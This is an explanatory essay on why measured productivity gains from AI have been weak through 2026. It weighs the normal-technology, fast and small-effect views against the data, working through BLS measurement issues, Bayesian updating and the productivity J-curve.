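# What weak AI productivity statistics say about how transformative AI will be

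## What productivity statistics measure and why they matter to the dispute about AI

Productivity is the ratio of what an economy produces to what it uses to produce it. When the ratio grows, people can have more goods and services without working longer, and over decades this growth accounts for most of the rise in living standards. In the United States, output per hour worked has risen by about 2.2 percent a year since 1947. If artificial intelligence (AI) changes the economy a great deal, this ratio should eventually rise, because a technology that does more of the work at lower cost raises output or reduces the inputs needed to produce it.

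Through 2026, AI's measured effect on productivity has been modest or hard to identify, and people disagree about what this means. Some take it as support for the normal-technology view, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's thesis that AI will have large effects but gradually. Others think the figures lag behind a large change or miss it. The disagreement depends partly on what the statistics count and how precisely they count it.

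### Output per hour and output per combined input

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Suppose a translation firm produces 1,000 pages in 100 hours, or 10 pages an hour, and then adopts an AI tool. If staff now produce 1,250 pages in the same 100 hours, labour productivity rises by 25 percent, to 12.5 pages an hour. It rises by the same amount if customers want no more pages than before and the firm delivers 1,000 pages in 80 hours, or if the firm shrinks to 900 pages and 72 hours.

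Output per hour can rise because the economy is making more or because people are working fewer hours, and the figure alone does not show which. In 2022, productivity at US businesses outside farming fell by 1.5 percent even though output grew by 2.5 percent, because hours grew by 4.0 percent. In 2024, hours were flat and nearly all the growth in output counted as productivity growth, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

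Measured productivity also depends on what counts as an hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes paid coffee breaks and machine downtime, according to the *Office of Productivity and Technology* chapter of its official Handbook of Methods. So if a worker uses AI to finish a report in half the time, then stays at the desk without producing anything more, measured productivity stays the same because output and hours worked are both unchanged.

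Labour productivity doesn't account for the cost of equipment, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates with an example about digging trenches. One firm digs a mile a day with ten people using shovels. Another digs a mile a day with two people and an excavator, so its labour productivity is five times as high. But if the excavator costs as much as eight workers, both firms spend the same to get the same trench. A third firm, with two workers and the same excavator, digs a mile and a half a day, so it gets more out of the same inputs than the second firm does, perhaps through better scheduling or training.

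Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined inputs, and it is equal for the first two firms and higher for the third. Statisticians obtain its growth by subtraction, using a method that the economist Robert Solow introduced in 1957:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital's share of costs × growth in capital) − (labour's share of costs × growth in labour)

Rearranging this gives the link between the two measures:

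labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × improvement in the skills and experience of the workforce)

In a hypothetical year, output per hour grows by 2.5 percent. Capital per hour grows by 4 percent and capital's share is 0.4, so capital contributes 1.6 percentage points of that growth. The workforce becomes 0.5 percent more skilled and labour's share is 0.6, so skills contribute another 0.3 points. The remaining 0.6 points are TFP growth.

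The distinction matters for AI because companies are spending heavily on data centres and software. That spending can raise output per hour, as the excavator does, with little or no gain in TFP. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco see roughly this split in recent US data, and a similar one in the mid-1990s.

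TFP, too, reflects more than technology. Because it is whatever remains after the subtraction, it also includes economies of scale, better management and errors in the other terms. The method also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale. The economist Moses Abramovitz called TFP a "measure of our ignorance". It also moves with the business cycle, because firms work their staff and machines harder in good times. The economist John Fernald's utilization-adjusted TFP series corrects for that.

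Both measures leave out a substantial part of the economy. The headline labour productivity series covers nonfarm business, about 76 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and excludes general government, households and the nonprofit institutions that serve them. Statisticians estimate output in the excluded sectors mainly from workers' pay, so measured output rises with input and measured productivity hardly changes, even when workers get more done. A tax office or public school that used AI to do twice as much would not raise the headline number.

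### Who compiles the figures, and how much they move

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), an agency of the US Department of Labor, publishes the American productivity figures, which it calculates from separate data on output and hours worked. Its *Sources and footnotes for tables* lists the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the Census Bureau and the Federal Reserve Board as the sources of the output data. The hours data come mostly from the BLS's own surveys of employers and households. A delay at one agency holds up the productivity figures, and a lapse in government funding pushed those for the last quarter of 2025 back to March 2026.

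The first estimate of labour productivity normally comes out within 40 days of the end of a quarter, the second about 30 days later, and the third about 60 days after the second. The third estimate of quarterly growth has differed from the first by between −1.1 and +1.4 percentage points about 80 percent of the time.

For the last quarter of 2025, for example, the bureau first estimated productivity growth at an annual rate of 2.8 percent. The revised release, reprinted in the trade paper Used Car News as *Productivity Increased in Q4*, lowered the rate to 1.8 percent because estimated output growth had fallen from 2.6 to 1.5 percent. Anyone who had read the first figure as a sign of AI's arrival would have had to lower it by a full percentage point within weeks.

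Revisions can also raise productivity estimates. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics incorporated corrected payroll records and lowered its count of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025. Output was unchanged, so measured productivity rose. With the revision and a new quarter of data, estimated annual productivity growth since late 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis revises the previous five years of output every year, and its occasional comprehensive revisions go back ten years, according to the publication timetable in the handbook of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*.

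Quarterly productivity growth rates are noisy even before anyone revises them, so growth over four quarters is the better guide. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the 5 November estimate of 3.6 percent, which is one quarter's growth scaled up to a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put growth over the four quarters to that point at 2.1 percent.

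TFP figures take longer to appear because they require estimates of the whole stock of capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes them once a year, and its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 came out in November 2026. The figures showing which industries became more efficient, with capital included, therefore reflect the use of AI models that were at least a year old by the time of the release.

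### General-purpose technologies and the Solow paradox

Economists expect AI to matter for national productivity because they consider it a general-purpose technology. Under the usual definition, from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, such a technology spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The standard example is steam power, whose most important early use was pumping water out of coal mines. It later led to new factory machinery, railways and steamships, and railway schedules in turn required standard time. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer also qualify.

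Such technologies have often spread visibly before they showed up in the data. In 1987, when computers were already common in American offices, Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. US labour productivity growth eventually picked up, averaging about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, and most economists give information technology much of the credit.

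Then growth fell back to about 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. These figures come from Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, a chapter first presented at a conference in September 2017. They counted similar slowdowns in 28 of 29 other countries, even as machine learning was rapidly getting better at recognizing images and speech. They called this combination a "redux" of Solow's paradox and forecast that AI's productivity gains would come after a delay.

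Optimists about AI can point to the delay between Solow's remark and the productivity boom that followed, and argue that today's weak figures mean little. The economist Robert Gordon drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the computer's history, that the boom was a one-off and growth then returned to a low normal. Both views accept that the computer raised productivity growth for about a decade. So even if the optimists are completely right, and AI follows this precedent, productivity growth would accelerate only by a historically ordinary amount.

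### How much growth would be transformative

Past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two, Chad Syverson writes in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington. Syverson is a University of Chicago economist who co-wrote the 2017 forecast. He notes that some AI boosters speak of 5 to 10 percent a year, which no one has ever observed across a whole economy.

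Writers set different thresholds for "transformative." A reasonable general definition is AI that raises economic growth by much more than earlier general-purpose technologies did, which on Syverson's numbers means well over 1.5 percentage points a year.

Actual US labour productivity growth has picked up by less than that. It averaged about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and about 2.2 percent a year from mid-2022, a difference of 0.7 points, whatever the cause. Compounded over ten years, output per hour rises from 100 to 116.1 at the lower rate and to 124.3 at the higher rate, which is 7 percent more. If hours worked per person do not change, income per person is also 7 percent higher. The table repeats this calculation for the other rates, adding the boosters' figures to growth of 1.5 percent.

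| Points added to annual growth | Output per hour after ten years (start = 100) | Gain over no acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 | – |
| 0.7 (the pickup since mid-2022) | 124 | 7% |
| 1.0 (past technologies, low end) | 128 | 10% |
| 1.5 (past technologies, high end) | 134 | 16% |
| 5 (boosters, low end) | 188 | 62% |
| 10 (boosters, high end) | 297 | 156% |

The effect of faster productivity growth depends as much on how long it lasts as on how much faster it is. Five extra percentage points of growth a year for only three years would leave output per hour about 16 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, roughly the gain a good general-purpose technology has produced in ten years.

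Automation must be extensive to noticeably raise national productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered what would happen if self-driving vehicles cut the number of US drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million with no loss of service. The same output would then need 120 million private-sector workers instead of 122 million, a 1.7 percent gain in labor productivity. Spread over ten years, the gain would add 0.17 percentage points to annual growth, which is well within the normal revision to a single quarter's estimate.

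An early AI contribution of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points could easily go undetected in the data, but a contribution of five points could not. Measured growth was 2.1 percent over the latest four quarters, so AI is not adding five points a year now unless the accounts miss most of the gain or the contribution from the rest of the economy has turned sharply negative.

### From weak figures to a modest future

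People who see the productivity record as a reason to expect little from AI, or to expect it late, rely on an inference with three steps:

1. The measured gains from AI are small.
2. Therefore the real gains are small.
3. Therefore later gains will be small or slow.

Each step can fail without the others.

The claim about measured gains is hard to establish because no official series isolates AI's contribution. Growth of 2.1 percent reflects everything that affected American business that year, so AI might account for none of the recent pickup or for much of it. Syverson concludes in the Economic Innovation Group essay that the economy-wide data do not yet settle whether AI is having an effect, let alone how large. Commentators often confuse a small effect with one that has not yet been identified.

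Measured productivity gains reflect the real ones only if the national accounts capture most of what AI does, and they may not. Consumers pay little or nothing for many digital services, so the benefit barely registers in GDP. Firms also spend on training and reorganization that the accounts do not record as investment. This can produce a productivity J-curve, with measured growth too low at first and too high later. There are reasonable grounds to doubt that free services explain weak measured growth, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four studies, using different data and methods, which found that mismeasurement was not the main cause of the slowdown after 2004. Earlier technologies also brought uncounted benefits, and growth would look slower than it is only if the uncounted benefits had increased.

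The last inference, from the present to the future, has the least statistical support. Using US data from 1948 to 2016, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that average productivity growth in one ten-year period hardly predicts growth in the next. An extra percentage point of labour productivity growth in one decade went with less than 0.1 points more in the following one, a result they could not distinguish from zero, and growth in the earlier decade explained under 1 percent of the variation in the later one. The figures for TFP were only slightly higher. Productivity data alone would not have predicted the slump of the early 1970s or the boom of the 1990s.

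The 50 observations behind that result are overlapping ten-year averages, so they contain only a handful of separate decades. The test also concerns growth in the whole economy, whereas the dispute is about one technology, and a technology's early returns might predict its later ones better than a national average does. Most importantly, if slow growth does not predict more slow growth, that removes a reason for pessimism but gives no reason to expect a boom, so the case for large later gains has to come from evidence about AI itself.

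## What each view of AI predicts for the productivity figures

Weak productivity figures are evidence against a large effect from AI only if a large effect would have shown up by now. Three views differ on whether and when to expect one. The small-effect view is that AI will never do much for the economy as a whole. The normal-technology view is that it will do a great deal, but over several decades. The fast view is that it will transform the economy within about a decade. Weak figures through 2026 are consistent with all three views, but fit some better than others.

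### The normal-technology view

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They reject the idea of AI as a kind of separate species that might become superintelligent and remake the economy in one jump. They use "normal" to include technologies as consequential as electricity and the internet, and they place their own expectations for AI's effect on jobs at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study it.

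Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change work slowly because there are several steps between a new AI method and a change in how people work. They distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to firms, norms and laws). In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan presents these as four stages, each with its own measure and its own limits on speed.

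| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much a tool helps professionals | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
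| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Turning a model into a useful product takes longer than people might expect from its test scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but most of a lawyer's work is unlike answering exam questions. Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers also have to improve the product through real use, which can be slow. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of road testing.

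People then have to find out where they can trust the product. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors spotting the illness first.

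Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate adaptation with the economic historian Paul David's account of electric power. Dynamos did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole layout around production lines, which required giving workers more autonomy and changing hiring and training.

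Productivity is therefore the last thing to change. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, weak figures in 2026 mean that firms and institutions have not yet reorganized around AI. The figures provide almost no evidence about how good the models are.

Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and many people found it underwhelming. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter of the same name, they replied that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a poor release nor a breakthrough should therefore change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

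The essay's argument is meant to hold however fast AI methods improve, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. But according to a footnote in the guide, the argument is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some such discontinuity arrives, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The view is therefore compatible with much better AI, provided the outside obstacles remain.

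### The small-effect and fast views

AI's effect could stay small if the obstacles are never removed, or if AI mostly improves things that make up little of the economy. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a forum post about the economist Eli Dourado's scepticism, describes a confident prediction that online video would never work. Faster processors and connections soon proved it wrong, but a prediction that online video would never contribute meaningfully to economic growth would have been right. According to the post, the biggest bottlenecks in some of the largest sectors are regulatory, legal and social, so better technology alone will not remove them.

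Kapoor and Narayanan name many of the same bottlenecks, but they expect people to work through them eventually, as they did with electricity. The two views can still be hard to tell apart in the statistics. Narayanan notes in his slides that most knowledge work now runs through the internet, yet the internet has had "small effects on productivity". AI could be normal in the same way, changing nearly every office job while leaving productivity growth about where the small-effect view puts it. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist about a paper by the economist Charles Jones, says that AI may advance rapidly and cause major changes while its effect on total growth looks modest for years, even a couple of decades.

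The best-known version of the fast view is AI 2027, a scenario published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The AI 2027 team, which includes the blogger Scott Alexander, replied to the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, or between 2027 and 2035 counting from 2025. In their scenario, the adopters who matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation and already use their own latest models. The team accepts that factories and other industrial users face more barriers, but expects AI to help overcome them.

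In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole disagreement comes down to whether AI can come to do everything a person can do. If it can, electricity is a much weaker precedent, because a dynamo could not redesign the factory that used it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as the core of the case for rapid diffusion, since sufficiently capable systems might adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems.

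### The dispute over how fast AI is spreading

People on the fast side often point to how quickly the public adopted AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of launch. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

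Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers measure the wrong thing. They write in the guide that deployment is not the same as diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effect depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, had been available for almost a year when the company disclosed that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

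They also dismiss the popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than other well-known services. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter depend on network effects, so they were less useful when they had few users. Spotify began as invitation-only, and Netflix required a subscription. Two months is long enough for curious people to try a chatbot but not to reorganize their work around it. Over the following year, ChatGPT apparently grew only from 100 million to 200 million users.

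The essay's main evidence is that although about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved it. The survey's researchers put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which in effect assumes that an hour of work with AI yields about 25 percent more. Spread over two years, this one-time rise in the level of productivity would add between 0.06 and 0.44 percentage points to annual growth, and most of that range would be very hard to see in national data.

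*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, makes two objections to this evidence. The first is that the essay compares AI with the personal computer, when social media, search engines and smartphones are more similar to AI and spread in years rather than decades. The second is that the survey leaves out companies that run AI through their own software and probably misses the heaviest individual users. The second objection is a good criticism of the survey, but it does less to explain weak productivity figures. If a firm's automated AI systems were producing far more with the same staff, output per hour would rise whether or not anyone had surveyed the staff.

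The AI Futures Project objects to counting hours of use. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official who asked a chatbot how to set tariffs could affect the whole economy in one session. This is a fair point about influence, but hours matter a great deal for productivity, because a tool that people use in 2 percent of their working time has to make that time much more valuable to raise the national average by much.

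Its other main argument is that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but doctors can use ChatGPT without asking anyone, and one study found that 76 percent of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. In *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay published on Second Thoughts, Steve Newman adds that fast-moving start-ups or lightly regulated countries might outcompete those that are slower to adopt AI. He also suggests that AI may adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies required firms to redesign them.

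Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander and his colleagues point by point because they thought the two sides disagreed about which questions were central. However, their guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, though their uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The gap between 12 and 76 percent probably reflects who answered each survey and what counted as use, so we can't learn much from either number about how far medical work has changed.

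They have also changed their minds about why AI seems to spread so fast. They first blamed a bias toward seeing the latest upheaval as the biggest. They now think AI really does feel different, because people used to have years to get used to a technology while prices fell, but now they must decide about each new capability the day it appears. They accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

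More recent data support parts of both accounts. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 percent of people surveyed used generative AI in May 2026. Nearly 90 percent of users used it every week, but only a quarter used it every day, or about 15 percent of everyone surveyed. The history of earlier technologies does not clearly support the prediction that adoption will take decades. Electricity took about 40 years to reach 70 percent of US households and the telephone about 60, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, but newer technologies have generally spread faster.

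The essay's claims about product development have held up worst. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2025 that developers still had to build applications by hand despite general AI methods, citing recommender systems with around a million lines of code. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that some companies' engineers now write very little code themselves, and that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code wrote about 90 percent of its own code. This considerably weakens the limit on how fast products can be built, at least for software. The limits on how fast people learn, organizations restructure and laws change remain, and they matter most for productivity.

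### Predictions for 2023–2026 and the 2030s

Few people on any side made numerical forecasts of productivity growth, so the predictions below are inferred from their arguments. The figure for the normal-technology view is Syverson's range for past general-purpose technologies.

| View | Productivity figures for 2023–2026 | Productivity figures for the 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Small effect | No visible contribution from AI | Still little or none, perhaps a few tenths of a point a year |
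| Normal technology | Little or none, because adaptation has barely begun | A gradual rise, perhaps eventually 1 to 1.5 points a year, though it could come later |
| Fast | Little, or the first signs of a rise, depending on how early AI spreads | A rise of well over 1.5 points a year by about 2035 |

The record so far easily fits the first column of predictions. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that average GDP growth and unemployment below 5 percent look like what one would expect from a normal general-purpose technology. They do, but the same figures would also fit a technology with hardly any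 effect.

The normal-technology view makes few predictions about dates. Narayanan and Kapoor told the AI 2027 team that the world in 2027 would look much like 2025, and they declined to describe 2035 or 2045. David found a lag of forty years for the dynamo, and the same lag from ChatGPT's release would end in 2062. "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't imply that AI must take that long, but weak figures throughout the 2030s would not refute the view, whereas a sudden jump across many industries at once would.

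Some people hold views that fall between the rows. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035. It objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology, and that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. On this view, the productivity figures of the next ten years will do almost nothing to settle how transformative AI will be.

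### How far weak figures should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should shift a set of beliefs. For each view, take the probability that someone gave it beforehand and multiply it by the chance of seeing the evidence if the view is true. Then divide each result by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to one:

P(view | weak figures) = P(view) × P(weak figures | view) ÷ the sum of that product over all three views

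Here "weak figures" means that by the end of 2026 AI's measured contribution is small or too uncertain to identify. The numbers in this example are made up for illustration.

| View | Belief before | Chance of weak figures by 2026 | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small effect | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 39% |
| Normal technology | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 37% |
| Fast | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 24% |

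The probability of the fast view drops from 33 to 24 percent. That matters but isn't decisive, and someone who started out strongly convinced should stay fairly convinced. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the other two views, a starting probability of 60 percent for the fast view would fall to 49 percent, and one of 10 percent would fall to about 7 percent.

Most of the result depends on the 0.60, and reasonable people could choose very different numbers.

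| Chance of weak figures if the fast view is true | Small effect, after | Normal technology, after | Fast, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.60 | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| 0.30 | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 49% | 46% | 5% |

The AI Futures Project has good reasons to choose a number near the top. Its members expect self-improvement to start between 2027 and 2035, so their forecast doesn't require a productivity boom by 2026. They also expect the decisive early use to be in laboratories, government and the military, and the headline productivity series excludes general government. Alexander also separates capability from diffusion. In a June 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 25 percent chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and he gave a separate timeline for its spread. One reader multiplied the two estimates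 and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work positions by 2030.

Weak productivity figures are less likely if the AI of 2023 to 2026 was transforming ordinary businesses, as some people expected. If AI slots easily into existing jobs, and bold firms are already outcompeting cautious ones, some of the gain should be visible by now. People who cite ChatGPT's rapid growth as proof that the old barriers have fallen therefore can't easily dismiss today's figures as uninformative. Adoption could be fast and the gains delayed, as happened with computers, but that explanation concedes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adaptation.

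Someone who chooses the probabilities after seeing the figures can keep almost any view from losing support. A fairer test is to ask how strong figures would have changed the probability of each view. With the original numbers, the chances of strong figures by 2026 are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 under the three views, and seeing them would have raised the probability of the fast view from 33 to 73 percent. Anyone who would have treated strong figures as powerful evidence for the fast view therefore has to accept weak figures as some evidence against it. The fast view loses less from weak figures than it would have gained from strong ones because, on these numbers, weak figures were more likely than not even if the fast view was correct.

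The small-effect and normal-technology views have almost equal probabilities in every row of the table. Weak figures multiply the odds of the small-effect view against the normal-technology view by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, regardless of the probability given to the fast view. More years of data would help distinguish the two. Suppose the figures remained weak through 2035, and that the chances of this were 0.90 if AI's effect is small, 0.60 if AI is a normal technology and 0.05 if the fast view is right. Starting again from one third each, the probabilities would become about 58, 39 and 3 percent. The fast view would then be very unlikely, while the normal-technology view would be less likely than the small-effect view but still quite plausible.

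## How unmeasured investment can hide productivity growth, and how much it could hide

People who expect a great deal from AI often argue that the productivity figures hide its effects. They may mean that the gains have not happened yet, that they exist but statisticians do not count them, or that they exist but nobody pays for them. These explanations lead to different predictions about later figures.

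The implementation lag is the time before a technology produces any gains. A bank that has bought AI licences but still processes loans the old way produces no more than before, so its weak productivity figures are accurate. Gao (2026), in *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率* ("Why have the billions poured into AI failed to raise productivity?"), reports the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom's view that major technologies usually take more than ten years to affect a whole economy. Bloom says the steam engine, the electric motor, the computer and the internet had almost no effect in their first five years.

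Some output also goes uncounted, such as the training and reorganization behind the productivity J-curve. Measured growth is therefore lower than actual growth for now, but will later be higher.

Finally, people get benefits from AI that have no price, such as a free chatbot's help in understanding a diagnosis. These benefits may never appear in the productivity figures, so they give no reason to expect a later boom in measured productivity. They would also have to grow very fast to hide much growth. RSM's *American economy is a resilient beast even as job creation slows* puts the US economy at about $30 trillion, so hiding one percentage point of growth would take about $300 billion of new unpriced benefits in one year. That is almost $900 for each US resident, and hiding another point the next year would take about $300 billion more on top of that.

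The implementation lag and the J-curve are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. While a firm is reorganizing to use AI, its investment in the reorganization goes uncounted, and the gains from working in the new way have not begun. The J-curve therefore implies that today's figures miss only the value of that investment. AI's future benefits are absent from the figures because they haven't happened yet.

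### How the J-curve arises

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson forecast a delayed payoff in 2017 and worked out the theory behind it in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Their 2018 working paper contains the full derivation.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who handle 1,000 claims a week. It moves ten of them to a year-long project to redesign claims handling around AI. The other 90 handle 900 claims a week. The insurer still pays for 100 people's hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But if the redesign is worth what it cost, the ten employees have produced as much value as before, and true productivity has not changed.

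In the following year, all 100 employees use the new process and handle 1,200 claims a week. Measured productivity rises 33 percent, from 9 claims per person to 12, but the true rise is 20 percent. Measured growth was too low in the first year and too high in the second, but it is accurate over the two years combined.

Measured total factor productivity (TFP) contains another error. The redesign now helps the staff produce more, as a machine might. If the insurer had bought a machine with the same effect, statisticians would have added it to the capital stock and subtracted its contribution before calculating TFP. Because they don't know about the redesign, they attribute the whole improvement to TFP. Early in a technology's life, the uncounted output matters more because firms have built little hidden capital. As that capital accumulates, the uncounted input matters more. The gap between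 measured and true growth is therefore negative at first and positive later, forming a rough J shape on a graph.

In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson points out that the national accounts treat the work of redesigning an organization arbitrarily. If the employees who did that work had built an office building instead, the accounts would have recorded the building as output.

This assumes that the redesign works. If it fails, the insurer has wasted ten people's labour for a year, and the official figures correctly showed no output. Nobody can reliably tell the two cases apart while the project is under way. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that some firms are in this position. They have hired many people to work out how to use AI, so their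 hours have risen and their output has not. He said that most firms have yet to use AI on any scale, and that perhaps 10 percent already get large gains from it.

### Why the uncounted share has to change

For the whole economy, the relation between measured and true output is

Y = (1 − η)Y*

where Y is measured output, Y* is true output and η (the Greek letter eta) is the share of true output that goes uncounted. In terms of growth,

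growth of Y ≈ growth of Y* + growth of (1 − η)

A high η makes measured output too low, but measured growth is too low only while η is rising. In the hypothetical economy below, hours are constant and true output grows by 2 percent a year, so measured growth differs from 2 percent only when η changes. The uncounted share, η, starts at 2 percent, rises by one point a year for three years, stays level for two and then falls back.

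| Year | True output | Uncounted share (η) | Measured output | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 2% | 98.0 | – |
| 1 | 102.0 | 3% | 98.9 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 104.0 | 4% | 99.9 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 106.1 | 5% | 100.8 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 108.2 | 5% | 102.8 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 110.4 | 5% | 104.9 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 112.6 | 4% | 108.1 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 114.9 | 3% | 111.4 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 117.2 | 2% | 114.8 | 3.1% |

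In the last column, growth slumps, recovers and then booms, although the economy's true growth never changes. Uncounted investment is highest in years 4 and 5, yet measured growth is correct in those years. So heavy spending on reorganizing for AI can explain weak measured growth only if that spending takes up a larger share of the economy each year.

The formula for TFP also has to deal with hidden inputs. Statisticians usually work out capital's share of income as whatever labour does not receive, which mixes the returns to hidden capital with those to ordinary capital. If hidden capital grows as fast as measured capital, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that

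true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of uncounted investment − growth of capital)

Suppose measured TFP growth is 1 percent a year, η is 5 percent and the capital stock is growing by 3 percent a year. If uncounted investment is growing by 20 percent a year, true TFP growth is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (20 − 3), or 1.8 percent, so the official figure is 0.8 points too low. If uncounted investment is shrinking by 10 percent a year, true TFP growth is 0.3 percent and the official figure is 0.7 points too high.

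### What the correction does to the record for computers and software

η does not appear in company accounts, so the three economists inferred it from stock prices. If investors value a firm at more than the cost of its measured assets, the difference should reflect assets that accountants have missed. The economists compared market values with measured assets for US listed companies from 1962 to 2017, using about 268,000 yearly observations of firms. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, as one would expect if the accounts had missed nothing. The figure for a dollar of accumulated research and development was about $1.50 to $2.80, depending on the specification.

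The hidden investment that accompanied research hardly distorted TFP growth, because research spending had been fairly steady for decades. Correcting for it lowered the TFP level at the end of 2017 by only 1.6 percent. Years 4 and 5 of the table show this case, where η is high but constant.

Computers and software had grown much faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues lacked company-level data on them, so they assumed that each dollar of computer capital came with $10 of market value, which implies $9 of hidden assets. They based this on a 2002 study that estimated about $12, with a standard error of $4. On that assumption, they estimated that adjusted TFP was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. Most of the gap came from software. In the late 1990s, unmeasured investment related to software made annual TFP growth look too low by as much as about 1.25 percentage points, on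 a three-year average. That understatement shrank to almost nothing by 2010 and had risen again to 0.30 points by the end of 2016.

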